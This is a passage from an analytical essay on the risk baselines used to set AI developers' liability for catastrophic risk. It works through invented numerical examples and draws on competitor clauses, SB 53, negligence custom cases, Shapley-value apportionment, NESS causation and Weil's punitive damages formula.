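If each company accepts an increase of up to 2 in 100,000, all five releases pass on a post-AI baseline, but only the first passes on a pre-AI baseline. Alaga and Chen describe this danger, in which every model looks safe enough by itself while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A company could even get a large increase past such a limit by splitting it across several releases.

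The problem is less serious if the increment sets a price instead of a limit. At $10 million for each 1 in 100,000, each company would pay $20 million for its own step, and the five together would pay $100 million, which is the whole increase over the pre-AI world. If *p₀* is the chance without AI and *pₙ* the chance after *n* releases, then

*(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = pₙ − p₀*

Each release's added risk is measured from the level the previous release reached, so the intermediate terms cancel when the increases are summed. The sum equals the total added risk only if every increase, however small, is attributed to some developer. Even then, a sixth company could release a model exactly as dangerous as the fifth company's and be assigned no added risk, although its model might be the one that attackers use.

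The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar choice between marginal assessments and static historical standards. A company using a static standard would fix its risk threshold at a particular time, such as 2023, and never adjust it. The Forum accepts that marginal assessments may let total risk rise gradually. But it worries that a static standard could put a company at a disadvantage to competitors with weaker safeguards, and that companies couldn't keep to one without industry-wide rules. It also objects to static standards because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

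An assessor could answer the last objection by comparing today's world with what it would be like without modern AI models, instead of with the world of 2023. Cheaper laboratory equipment, for example, may make attacks with biological weapons more likely even without AI, and a comparison with 2023 would wrongly attribute that increase to AI. The other objections, which are about competition, may explain why a company would refuse to follow a static standard, but they aren't reasons to think that the standard measures risk wrongly.

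A company can also use both baselines. Anthropic defines one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons partly by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic could still argue that releasing it adds little risk because competitors' models are already available. The company would then be using the pre-AI baseline to decide whether the model counts as dangerous and the post-AI baseline to help decide whether to release it.

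### Baselines in statutes and codes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to adopting a pre-AI baseline. It requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore exclude the risk from instructions that are also in a public textbook, but not from instructions otherwise available only through a rival's chatbot.

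This exclusion covers only information, so it wouldn't help a developer whose model carried out a cyberattack by itself. A document that somebody published last week also counts, so the exclusion doesn't fix the comparison world at 2023.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, was closer to tort law. It covered harms that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled" and prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of them. A court deciding what was unreasonable might well have considered whether the developer took due care, with industry practice as evidence. Legislators later removed the prohibition and brought the act much closer to California's. The final version takes effect in January 2027.

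The European Union's AI Act addresses "systemic risk", which it ties to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following the accompanying Code of Practice, which contains a limited post-AI baseline. Its Commitment 6, on security, exempts a model less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Williams and colleagues think this allows companies to compare security risks with those of open models, but they find it unclear whether a company may do the same for safety risks. The exemption depends on what is publicly available, regardless of how careless a competitor has been.

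The Code also lets a company skip some evaluation steps for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference model's own risks have to be acceptable, so the company can't choose just any competitor's model.

California's law also requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The law doesn't specify what happens if those practices are too weak, but negligence law has a rule for that case.

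### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale struck off New Jersey and sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that received them took shelter. The *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper* had no working receivers. Tug owners didn't generally supply them at the time, although a suitable set cost little.

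In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible anyway. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but he said that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

American courts still follow this approach outside a few special areas. Whether a defendant followed custom is evidence of whether it took reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. If a plaintiff in the example argues that the developer should have taken precaution B, the developer can show that no rival runs strict access checks. The court will consider this but may still decide that the checks were worth their cost, in which case the rivals' practice doesn't set the baseline.

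Industry custom can be useful evidence. If most companies in an industry take a precaution, it is feasible, and a court can find out what it costs. If none of them takes it, a judge should at least ask whether they know of a drawback that the plaintiff has missed. A ruling that an industry's normal practice is careless also affects every firm in it, so a court has reason to be more cautious than when it rules on one firm's mistake.

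Courts have traditionally deferred most to doctors. In malpractice cases, they commonly ask whether a doctor followed accepted professional practice, since judges and jurors know too little medicine to set a better standard. Courts have made exceptions even here, as in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), where the Washington Supreme Court held ophthalmologists liable for not giving a simple, inexpensive glaucoma test to a woman in her early thirties, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40.

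Deferring to common practice also makes sense when the people at risk are customers who understand the danger and can pay to reduce it. A firm that omits a worthwhile precaution should then lose business to one that offers it, so common practice is likely to be reasonable. One could criticize *The T.J. Hooper* on this ground, because a barge owner who hires a tug can demand a radio.

An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt strangers, who can't demand precautions in this way. AI practices have also had little time to be tested. In an older industry with frequent accidents, firms learn which precautions work and pay claims when they omit them. AI developers get little such feedback about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a safeguard that worked on one model may not work on the next.

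The small number of companies makes the evidence weaker still. If hundreds of independent firms settle on the same precaution, they have probably learned something about its value, but six companies that watch one another closely may only have copied each other, especially if some have written policies of responding to competitors' safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that harmonised practices could help settle which baseline companies should use. Such practices would give courts a clearer custom to consider, but the likely defendants would have written it.

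A developer that relies on a competitor clause could end up in a worse legal position. Williams and colleagues point out that a company which recognises a risk, adopts a safeguard and later weakens it in response to a competitor will struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. The old safeguard also shows that the precaution was feasible, and the company's accounts may show what it cost. If the developer in the example had installed the access checks and then removed them because its rivals had none, it would have saved $20 million and added $30 million of expected harm. A plaintiff could use those figures as strong evidence that the checks were worth keeping.

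### A charge for risk above industry practice

Suppose a court or regulator nevertheless charged the developer only for risk above the rivals' 8 in 100,000. The next table compares that charge with the charge for risk above due care. The developer's bill is what it spends on precautions plus the charge.

| Precautions taken | Risk (per 100,000) | Cost of precautions | Bill if charged above industry practice | Bill if charged above due care |
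|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $0 | $20M | $70M |
| B | 7 | $20M | $20M | $60M |
| A | 6 | $10M | $10M | $40M |
| A and B | 3 | $30M | $30M | $30M |

Because industry practice falls short of due care, this baseline is too high, and the developer stops adding precautions too soon. It installs the filter (precaution A) but not the access checks, which would cost it $20 million and save it nothing. Skipping the checks leaves society $10 million worse off, because they would have prevented $30 million of expected harm.

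The developer would add the access checks if the regulator also paid it $10 million for every 1 in 100,000 by which its risk fell below the baseline. The filter alone would cost $10 million and bring in $20 million, a net gain of $10 million. Both precautions would cost $30 million and bring in $50 million, a net gain of $20 million. A regulator with a budget could run such a scheme, but courts don't pay defendants for being safer than their rivals.

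### Baselines that depend on competitors' behaviour

So far the example has held the rivals' risk fixed at 8 in 100,000, but in reality each company is also part of the others' baseline. Suppose five developers have the same costs and risks as the one in the example, and each pays only for its risk above the average of the other four.

If none of the five developers takes any precautions, the average is 10 in 100,000 and nobody pays anything. A developer that installed the filter would spend $10 million and save nothing. If all five take due care, the average is 3 in 100,000. A developer that dropped the access checks would then save $20 million and owe $30 million, so it keeps them. The rule therefore preserves good practice if the industry already has it but gives a careless industry no reason to improve.

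Suppose that all five take due care until one of them, perhaps in a country where courts can't reach it, drops both precautions. The average that each of the others faces rises to 4.75 in 100,000. Dropping the access checks would raise a developer's own risk to 6 and cost it $12.5 million in charges but save it $20 million, so all four drop them. The average each of them faces then rises to 7. They keep the filter, because dropping it as well would save only $10 million and cost $30 million. One company's defection has led the other four to add a total of $120 million of expected harm to save $80 million.

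The result depends on how the regulator combines the competitors' risks. If it used the median instead of the average, the baseline would stay at 3 in 100,000 and nobody would follow the defector. If it used the riskiest competitor, the other four could drop both precautions without paying anything. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old one are closer to the riskiest-competitor rule, since a single dangerous competitor can trigger them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer helps only somewhat, because a developer with just a filter would still be more protective than one with no precautions. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase has to provide most of the restraint. Whether total risk stays the same when a rival is already riskier is a separate question.

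Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, because the least responsible company effectively sets the baseline for everyone else. They add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more people.

They also describe a slower process, in which several companies each weaken their safeguards in small steps. OpenAI's framework rules out a "meaningful" increase in risk, and Anthropic's old policy relied on the increase being "small", but neither company defined its term with a number. Suppose each of the five developers considers an increase of 0.5 in 100,000 too small to matter, and twice relaxes its safeguards enough to raise risk by that amount. Together they have added 5 in 100,000, or $50 million of expected harm.

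It is unclear how likely either process is. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a developer pauses and careless competitors set the pace, had not yet arisen. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is some evidence that competition erodes standards, because it gave up its pause commitment, saying that competitors might not match it. But the company weakened a promise about the future and left its existing safeguards in place. If Anthropic keeps its new commitment to copy better safeguards, that would raise the industry's baseline.

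### Comparability, fairness and GAMAB

One argument for using competitors as the baseline is that comparing two models' risks is easier than estimating either one's absolute risk. Nobody can say with confidence whether a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is 10 in 100,000 or 1 in 100,000. But an evaluator can send the same dangerous requests to two models and count how many each one answers. Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk for this reason.

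This is a good argument for measuring relative risk, but the baseline could equally be the developer's own model with the missing filter added, instead of a competitor's model. That comparison is closer to the one used in negligence law, and the developer already has the information to make it, whereas a comparison with a rival requires the rival's cooperation or a good deal of guesswork. With either baseline, a court would still have to convert the ratio into an absolute probability to award damages.

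Another argument for a baseline of industry practice is fairness. If every developer omits access checks and a court holds only one of them liable, that company pays for a practice they all shared, and its competitors gain an advantage. Negligence law's remedy is to hold all of them to due care. A baseline of industry practice also treats typical firms alike, but by making none of them liable for the shared practice. The fairness argument is stronger when some competitors are beyond the reach of the courts, because a company that has to pay may then lose users to one that doesn't.

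A developer can find out what its competitors do today but can only guess what a court will require years later. This is a sensible reason to treat custom as evidence, particularly when nobody could have known that a better precaution existed. The reason is weaker when the developer's own staff had identified a cheap and effective precaution that the industry didn't use.

The best precedent for comparing a new system with existing ones is GAMAB, a principle from European transport named from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A new railway line can be worse in one respect if it is at least as safe overall. Railways have long accident records, so engineers can estimate the existing level of safety much better than anyone can for AI.

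Under a competitor clause, a dangerous release can loosen the standard for everyone else, whereas a regulator applying GAMAB would have refused to approve the release. In the example, a GAMAB regulator that took the typical rival as the existing standard would reject the developer's model with no precautions, at 10 in 100,000, and accept it with the filter, at 6 in 100,000. If the regulator then treated the filtered model as the state of the art, the next model would have to be at 6 in 100,000 or lower, so the standard could tighten over time but not loosen.

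However, the principle wouldn't require anyone to add the access checks, because a company could keep releasing models at 6 in 100,000. It also applies to one system at a time, so ten models that each meet the standard may create much more total risk than one. Similarly, doubling the number of equally safe trains roughly doubles the number of accidents.

If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators of biological research may similarly think that one more adds relatively little risk, but that work on a new pathogen would need much stronger justification. Williams and colleagues note that this reasoning happens under strict regulatory oversight, which AI developers don't have.

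The Frontier Model Forum suggests a voluntary version of this idea, in which developers would commit to standards at least as strict as those already common in the industry and share enough information for others to check. This could prevent some of the slide in the five-developer example if all five took part. But without a regulator to keep dangerous systems off the market, a company outside the agreement could still release one, and the others would have to decide whether to include its model in the baseline.

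## Does it matter that a rival would have released a similar model?

A developer accused of adding catastrophic risk can make the replacement argument that its customers, including any attackers, would otherwise have used a rival's model. If everyone would have switched to that model, and it was equally capable and equally poorly guarded, then blocking the release would not have reduced the danger.

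The competitor clauses in company safety frameworks use similar reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects to Microsoft's clause because it makes the company's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

In the invented example, the argument is only partly true. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe from the developer's model, *q* the chance if a typical rival served the same users, and *d* the share of use that would move to rivals. Then the increment is

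*r − d × q = 10 − (0.75 × 8) = 4 in 100,000*

| Share of use that would move | Risk that reappears at rivals (per 100,000) | Developer's increment (per 100,000) | Increment in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | $100M |
| Half | 4 | 6 | $60M |
| Three quarters | 6 | 4 | $40M |
| All | 8 | 2 | $20M |

Even if every user moved to a rival, the increment would still be $20 million, because the developer handles its model worse than its rivals handle theirs. The argument also gets weaker as the rivals get more careful, so a developer that wants a small increment has to argue that its rivals are careless. If they took due care, a risk of only 2.25 in 100,000 would reappear, and the increment would be $77.5 million.

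### Rivals held fixed or free to respond

A no-deployment baseline has to specify what rivals would do. If they would serve only their existing customers, the developer's users would go without, and the figure is $100 million. If they would take on those users, the figure is $40 million. The but-for test doesn't settle which to assume. It removes the defendant's conduct and holds everything else fixed, but that could mean holding fixed either the rivals' customers or their willingness to accept new ones.

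Predicting a rule's effect requires accounting for how rivals would respond. In the earlier example, strict liability kept a careful developer out of the market because its release was worth only $45 million to it. That seemed to prevent $30 million of residual harm. But if the users it would have served go to rivals that create $60 million of expected harm in serving them, total expected harm rises by $30 million.

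This is a real drawback of making one developer pay while its rivals pay nothing. But if the rivals also had to pay for the harm from their models, they would have a reason to take more care or turn some of those users away. Their response depends partly on the liability rule, so a court that assumes they would be careless may be assuming that nobody will hold them liable.

### Whether attackers would switch

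*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines ordinary use through data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models. It found that some new models mainly attracted new users, while others mainly took demand from competitors. The displacement rate therefore varies by model, and a developer would need evidence about its own model before claiming that three quarters of its use would have gone elsewhere.

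Catastrophic misuse depends on what attackers would do, and they may not behave like other customers. If three quarters of customers would switch to the rival's model but only half of attackers would, the increment for misuse would be $60 million instead of $40 million.

Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival. The same conditions help show whether an attacker without access to one model would do as well with another.

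Attackers may not know that the rival's model would help them, since information about dangerous capabilities is often not public. Someone planning an attack might use the best-known model, even if a more obscure one has weaker safeguards.

Switching must also be easy. It usually is, but moving from a company-hosted model to one that users run themselves can require computing power and technical skill. Williams and colleagues question both this condition and the previous one.

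They think the remaining condition, that attackers gain nothing from using two models together, is unlikely to hold. One model might be better at planning an attack and another at writing the code for it. If so, a second model adds risk even when every attacker already has the first. Fradkin found that apps commonly use several models at once, and attackers may well do the same.

Accidents raise a different issue because they need no attacker. Williams and colleagues give examples such as models that worsen users' mental health or give harmful medical advice. These harms grow with the number of people exposed to a risky model. A release that only moves people between equally risky models leaves the number of accidents about the same, but a release that attracts new users increases it.

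The replacement argument is weakest for loss of control, in which a model escapes or acts against its developer's wishes. A rival's model can escape whether or not this developer's model does, and keeping one model off the market doesn't require another to take its place. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, a second such model could double the risk. With independent chances, the exact total is

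*1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%*

The total risk would be below 2% if the two models shared a flaw that made them fail together, and it would stay at 1% if they always failed together. It could exceed 2% if escaped models exchanged code or made each other's behaviour worse.

### The missing 18 in 100,000

Suppose a market consists of three identical developers, and each one's model has an 8 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The total is 24 in 100,000, or $240 million of expected harm. If one developer left, its users would move to the other two and raise their combined risk by 6 in 100,000, so the total would fall only to 22 in 100,000.

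Each developer can therefore say truthfully that it adds 2 in 100,000. The three increments sum to 6 in 100,000. No developer's increment includes the remaining 18 in 100,000, or $180 million of expected harm, even though all of it would disappear if none of the three deployed.

The shortfall arises because each of the three developers measures its effect as if it had released its model last, with the other two already in the market. When companies release models in sequence and each measures its effect from the risk level after the previous release, the effects add up to the total.

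The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the developers could have arrived. Let *v(S)* be the chance of catastrophe if only the developers in group *S* deploy. If there are *n* developers, and *s* is the number in *S*, developer *i*'s share is

*φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − 1 − s)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]*

where the sum covers every group *S* that doesn't include *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds when it joins the group, and the first is the proportion of possible orders in which exactly that group arrives before *i*.

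Suppose one developer alone in the market would create a risk of 19 in 100,000, because it would pick up many of the others' users. Two developers together would create a risk of 22 in 100,000, and three would create 24. A developer then adds 19 if it enters first, 3 if it enters second and 2 if it enters third. Each position is equally likely, so its share is the average of these, or 8 in 100,000.

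The invented figure of 19 doesn't affect this result. If a sole developer would create *x*, the three contributions are *x*, *22 − x* and 2, which always sum to 24. A shorter proof uses the principle of symmetry, by which developers that contribute in the same way get the same share. The shares must add up to 24, so each of the three developers gets 8. Lando and Schweizer (2021) explain in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* that the Shapley value is the only division that meets these two requirements and depends only on what each party adds.

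Developers that would create different amounts of risk get different shares. If we treat the original developer's rivals as one party and count only the risk from the developer's own users, the developer alone would create a risk of 10 in 100,000 and the rivals alone would create 6. With both in the market the risk is 10, because the developer's users stay with it. The developer adds 10 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 7 in 100,000, or $70 million. (This equals its increment over due care only by coincidence.) The rivals add 6 if they come first and nothing if they come second, so their share is 3, or $30 million.

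That compromise between $100 million and $40 million charges the rivals $30 million for users they would have served but didn't. Tort law usually treats being ready to cause a harm differently from causing it.

### Several sufficient causes

Courts have long dealt with defendants who each say that the harm would have happened without them. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway Co.* (1927), a fire that the railway had negligently started merged with another fire and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. Under the but-for test, something is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, so neither fire was a cause. Open Casebook's *Causation*, a chapter for law students, explains that courts tend to reject this result because it would leave nobody liable when there was more negligence than needed to cause the harm.

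Wright (2003) defends a different test, NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. The railway's fire, together with oxygen and fuel, was enough to burn the property, and the oxygen and fuel alone would not have been. The same is true of the other fire, so both were causes.

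The test also works when no single contribution is enough. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), 26 mills discharged sewage and other waste into a creek and made the plaintiff's property useless. No mill discharged enough to do this alone, and presumably the creek would still have stunk without any one of them. Each mill still passes the test because its waste completed a sufficient set when combined with the waste of just enough of the others.

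Williams and colleagues compare AI developers to the owners of five asbestos mines. A worker spends time in all five, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Each owner can say that protecting the worker at its own mine would have made no difference, because the other four exposed him to more than enough asbestos. Under the NESS test, each mine is a cause, because its exposure combined with that of one other mine is enough to cause the disease. Williams and colleagues note that courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

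The analogy fits an attack in which several models gave overlapping help. It fits less well when an attacker used only the developer's model but would have used a rival's if necessary. All five mines exposed the worker to asbestos, but the rival's model played no part in the attack.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Wright calls a fire preempted if it reaches a house that another fire has already burned down. The second fire would have destroyed the house but didn't, so it isn't a cause. An unused rival model is also preempted. Although it was available, the attacker used the developer's model, and under the NESS test that model caused the harm.

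The developer might still avoid paying. Wright argues that a defendant who wrongfully caused a harm shouldn't be liable if the same harm would almost certainly have happened without anyone's wrongful conduct, because the victim is then no worse off for the wrongdoing. He would require the defendant to prove this, and showing that the harm would probably have happened anyway wouldn't be enough.

Two English cases show why the wrongdoing matters. In *Baker v. Willoughby*, the defendant injured a man's leg. A thief later shot the same leg, and surgeons had to amputate it. The defendant was still liable for the continuing disability. In *Jobling v. Associated Dairies*, a later illness that was nobody's fault would have disabled the victim anyway, and the defendant's liability ended at that point.

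On Wright's view, the developer in the example has two problems. The chance that users would have moved to a rival is only three-quarters, well short of near certainty. The rivals are also careless, so harm through their models would generally have involved wrongful conduct too. A developer would have a better defence if the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded with a textbook, or with the model of a rival that took due care.

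Some rivals may be impossible to sue, but that probably shouldn't help the developer either. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a federal statute protected a cigarette manufacturer from claims that it had failed to warn smokers after 1965. The court didn't let the manufacturer escape liability for its earlier failures by pointing to the possible effects of the later ones. Wright concludes more generally that conduct still counts as wrongful even if the person responsible has an immunity or a similar excuse. A foreign rival that can't be sued seems comparable.

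These rules are not settled. Lando and Schweizer report that American courts have often held a careless defendant liable even when the other sufficient cause was innocent, while Wright thinks the decisions mostly support his limit. Courts have also excused defendants when both causes were wrongful. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, a company leased out a car with defective brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying the brakes. The court held that the company hadn't caused the injury. But in a later case, a man died of two gunshot wounds, either of which would have killed him, and his family won an appeal against the maker of his defective bulletproof vest, even though a sound vest could have stopped only one bullet.

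### Incentives when several parties are careless

Shavell showed in 1980 that the but-for test allows an efficient outcome even when several people could cause the same harm. If everyone else takes care, a careless person causes harm that would not otherwise have happened and expects to pay for it, so he takes care too. Lando and Schweizer accept this but show that there can also be a stable outcome in which nobody takes care.

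In their example, two firms can pollute a river. If only one pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth 1, and each firm can prevent its own pollution at a cost of 49. Both should do so, because that costs 98 in total and saves fish worth 100.

| What a polluting firm faces | If the other firm prevents pollution | If the other firm pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| Charge under the but-for test | 70 | 30 |
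| Charge under the Shapley value | 70 | 50 |
| Cost of preventing its own pollution | 49 | 49 |

If both firms pollute, each adds 30 dead fish to the 70 that the other would have killed alone. Under the but-for test, each would rather pay 30 than spend 49 on prevention, so both keep polluting and together pay 60 for harm of 100. Under the Shapley value, each firm pays the average of the 70 it would add alone and the 30 it adds when the other pollutes, which is 50, just enough to make prevention worthwhile.

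Lando and Schweizer prove more generally that if careless parties together pay for all the harm their carelessness caused, every stable outcome is efficient. The Shapley value meets this condition, and so does the NESS test if the victim can recover every loss for which the test makes someone liable. The but-for test can fail to meet it when the parties' separate contributions add up to less than the total harm, as with the fish and the three AI developers.

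Their model leaves out chance, and they warn that the bad outcome may disappear when accidents are rare and the risks largely independent, because two careless parties will then seldom cause the same accident. In the AI example, if two unrelated models each have a 10 in 100,000 risk of causing a catastrophe, the probability that both do is only 1 in 100 million.

Displacement can bring the problem back, because an attacker whom one developer turns away can try another. Suppose access checks (precaution B) shift 60% of the risk they block to rivals without such checks, the same proportion as when the developer withdraws its model. The checks then prevent only $12 million of expected harm instead of $30 million, so they are no longer worth their $20 million cost to a developer acting alone.

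If every rival already had equally effective checks, the blocked attackers would have nowhere easier to go, and the checks would prevent the full $30 million. Like the two polluters, the developers could settle into a pattern where all of them run checks or one where none do. If none do, each can correctly say that its own checks would have done little. A court that accepted this excuse from every developer would keep the industry in the worse pattern. If it refused to count the harm that careless rivals would have done, it would charge each developer $30 million for omitting the checks, which is enough to make all of them install some.

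A court can use the NESS test to identify who caused a harm, but the test doesn't measure how much each party contributed. The Shapley value measures this, but it requires estimates for markets that never existed. With five unequal developers, there are 32 possible combinations, from an empty market to all five. Courts that divide a harm among polluters have sometimes used simpler measures, such as the amount or toxicity of each one's waste. A court could similarly divide AI risk by each developer's share of use, adjusted for how well that developer guards its model. This would also assign 8 in 100,000 to each of the three identical developers.

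### A careful entrant's negative increment

If the baseline includes rivals' models, a developer that takes due care has a risk increment of *3 − 6 = −3* in 100,000, or −$30 million, because it draws users away from careless competitors.

That is a good reason for a regulator not to block the release, at least if the regulator can't make the rivals safer. It is also a reasonable answer to the claim that a company worried about catastrophic risk should never sell a powerful model. But it applies only to the careful release. With the filter alone, the developer's risk is 6 in 100,000, the same as if it had stayed out, and with no precautions the developer adds $40 million of expected harm. A company that says it entered the market to keep out less careful developers has to be more careful than they are.

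The negative figure also depends on the rivals being careless. If they took due care, the same careful developer would add a risk of 0.75 in 100,000. The negative figure applies only to risks that move with users from one company to another. The developer's entry doesn't stop a rival's model from escaping, so any loss-of-control risk from the developer's own model adds to the total.

Even if a developer's added risk is negative, it still owes the people its model injures. Wright discusses a defendant who wrongfully breaks a man's leg, which makes the man miss a flight that then crashes. The defendant saved the man's life but still has to pay for the leg, and people generally can't demand payment for a benefit nobody asked for. The AI developer has a weaker case than this defendant for reducing what it owes, because the people its model injures may not be the ones who would have suffered if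 it hadn't released the model.

A similar problem appears in Lando and Schweizer's example of a doctor who prescribes a lethal drug and a nurse who carelessly forgets to give it. The patient survives but gets worse for lack of treatment. If the setback is a harm of 1 and death would have been a harm of 10, the nurse's Shapley value is −4 and the doctor's is 5. Since nobody can pay a negative amount and the harm was only 1, the doctor pays 1 and the nurse pays nothing. Under the NESS test, the nurse pays for the whole setback, because her omission caused it and the doctor's drug never reached the patient.

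Like the nurse, the careful AI developer prevents a worse harm, but it hasn't been careless. Its Shapley value is zero, the average of the 3 in 100,000 it would add alone and the 3 in 100,000 it removes when rivals are present. The rivals' share is the whole 3 in 100,000, even though that risk comes from the developer's model. The developer would owe the full $30 million for that risk under strict liability and nothing under negligence. A court could reach either result without knowing anything about the rivals.

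## How does the baseline change a punitive award for catastrophic risk?

Under Weil's proposal, a developer whose model causes a near miss would pay punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened instead. The award depends on how much catastrophic risk the court attributes to the developer, which in turn depends on the baseline. The court also has to divide the money among the people injured in the near miss. If it uses one baseline for the total and another for the division, it can collect the wrong amount even when all its estimates are correct.

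### Weil's formula

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives this formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

*N* is the total expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the same conduct, so *CP/CT* is the plaintiff's share of that compensable harm.

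*EP* is an elasticity, the percentage by which the uninsurable risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected injury by 1%. If precautions halve her expected injury, *EP* is 1 when they also halve the uninsurable risk and 0.2 when they reduce it by only 10%. *EA* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harm, so the last fraction increases the award for plaintiffs whose injuries are more closely tied to the catastrophic risk.

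A court needs a dividing line between *N* and *CT*. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview from April 2024, Weil said insurance policies then covered at most around $10 billion. He would set the line low at first and raise it for a developer that proved it could buy more cover. Harms above the line would count towards *N*, and the developer would pay ordinary damages for harms below it.

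Suppose the careless model in the invented example causes $20 million of ordinary injuries, and one software company suffers $5 million of them. If all the injuries have the same elasticity, the company receives a quarter of *N*.

| Baseline used for *N* | *N* | Company's punitive award | Award as a multiple of its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment, rivals ignored | $100M | $25M | 5 |
| Due care | $70M | $17.5M | 3.5 |
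| No deployment, rivals counted | $40M | $10M | 2 |
| Industry practice | $20M | $5M | 1 |

Weil's definition gives the $25 million award. He defines *N* as the uninsurable risk generated by training and deploying the system, as a reasonable person would have estimated it at the time. He doesn't subtract the risk that a careful release would have left, or the risk that would have arisen from users turning to a rival instead. He therefore uses a no-deployment baseline, which suits his case for strict liability.

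The elasticities instead measure what would change if the developer deployed the model with more precautions, which is closer to the comparison in negligence law. But the formula uses them only to divide the award among the plaintiffs. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.1, the plaintiffs would still collect $100 million in total, even though precautions against their injuries would barely reduce the catastrophic risk.

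Suppose instead that the software company's injury has an elasticity of 0.2, while the other $15 million of injuries have an elasticity of 1. The average, weighted by the size of each injury, is 0.8. The company's award falls to $6.25 million, and the other plaintiffs share $93.75 million. (The average has to be weighted in this way, or the awards won't add up to *N*.)

Weil designed the formula so that a developer couldn't reduce its punitive damages just by preventing ordinary injuries. If the developer cut those injuries from $20 million to $10 million without reducing the catastrophic risk, the remaining plaintiffs would still share $100 million in punitive damages, and a plaintiff who lost $5 million would receive $50 million of that. But if the developer prevented every ordinary injury, nobody could sue, and it would pay nothing for the unchanged catastrophic risk. Weil told AXRP that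 he worries about this failure.

Weil defines *CT* as expected harm, but he thinks courts could estimate the harm the system actually did, because the developer would presumably withdraw it after a near miss. These amounts can differ greatly. Suppose a model has a one in four chance of a near miss that does $80 million of harm, so its expected ordinary harm is $20 million. If the court divides by the expected $20 million, the plaintiffs collect $400 million after a near miss, and the developer's expected punitive bill is $100 million. If the court divides by the actual $80 million, the plaintiffs collect $100 million, and the expected bill is $25 million. Dividing by actual harm therefore charges the developer the right amount only if a near miss is almost certain. The examples below assume it is, so expected and actual harm are both $20 million.

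### Mixing baselines within one award

The formula works neatly under strict liability because everyone the model injures can recover. In a negligence case, plaintiffs recover only for injuries that due care would have prevented. Suppose due care would have prevented 70% of the ordinary harm, just as it would have removed 70% of the catastrophic risk, and the evidence shows which injuries it would have prevented. Successful claims then total $14 million, and plaintiffs with the other $6 million of injuries receive neither compensatory nor punitive damages.

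The court can set *N* in the formula at either $100 million or $70 million, and *CT* at either $20 million or $14 million.

| *N* | *CT* | Punitive damages per dollar of successful claims | Total punitive damages collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70M | $14M | $5.00 | $70M |
| $100M | $14M | $7.14 | $100M |
| $70M | $20M | $3.50 | $49M |
| $100M | $20M | $5.00 | $70M |

The top row uses due care as the baseline throughout and collects $70 million, which is the expected harm from the developer's negligence.

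Combining $100 million with $14 million makes the developer pay for the whole catastrophic risk, including the $30 million that due care would have left. A court might want this result if it had deliberately adopted the whole-harm reading of negligence, but if it thought it was charging only for the negligence, it would overcharge by $30 million.

Combining $70 million with $20 million counts the benefit of due care twice. It removes the residual risk from *N*, then assigns 30% of the remainder to plaintiffs who can't collect it, so the developer pays only $49 million. A court could easily make this mistake, even if both experts are right, by taking the wrongful part of the catastrophic risk from one expert and the total harm from another.

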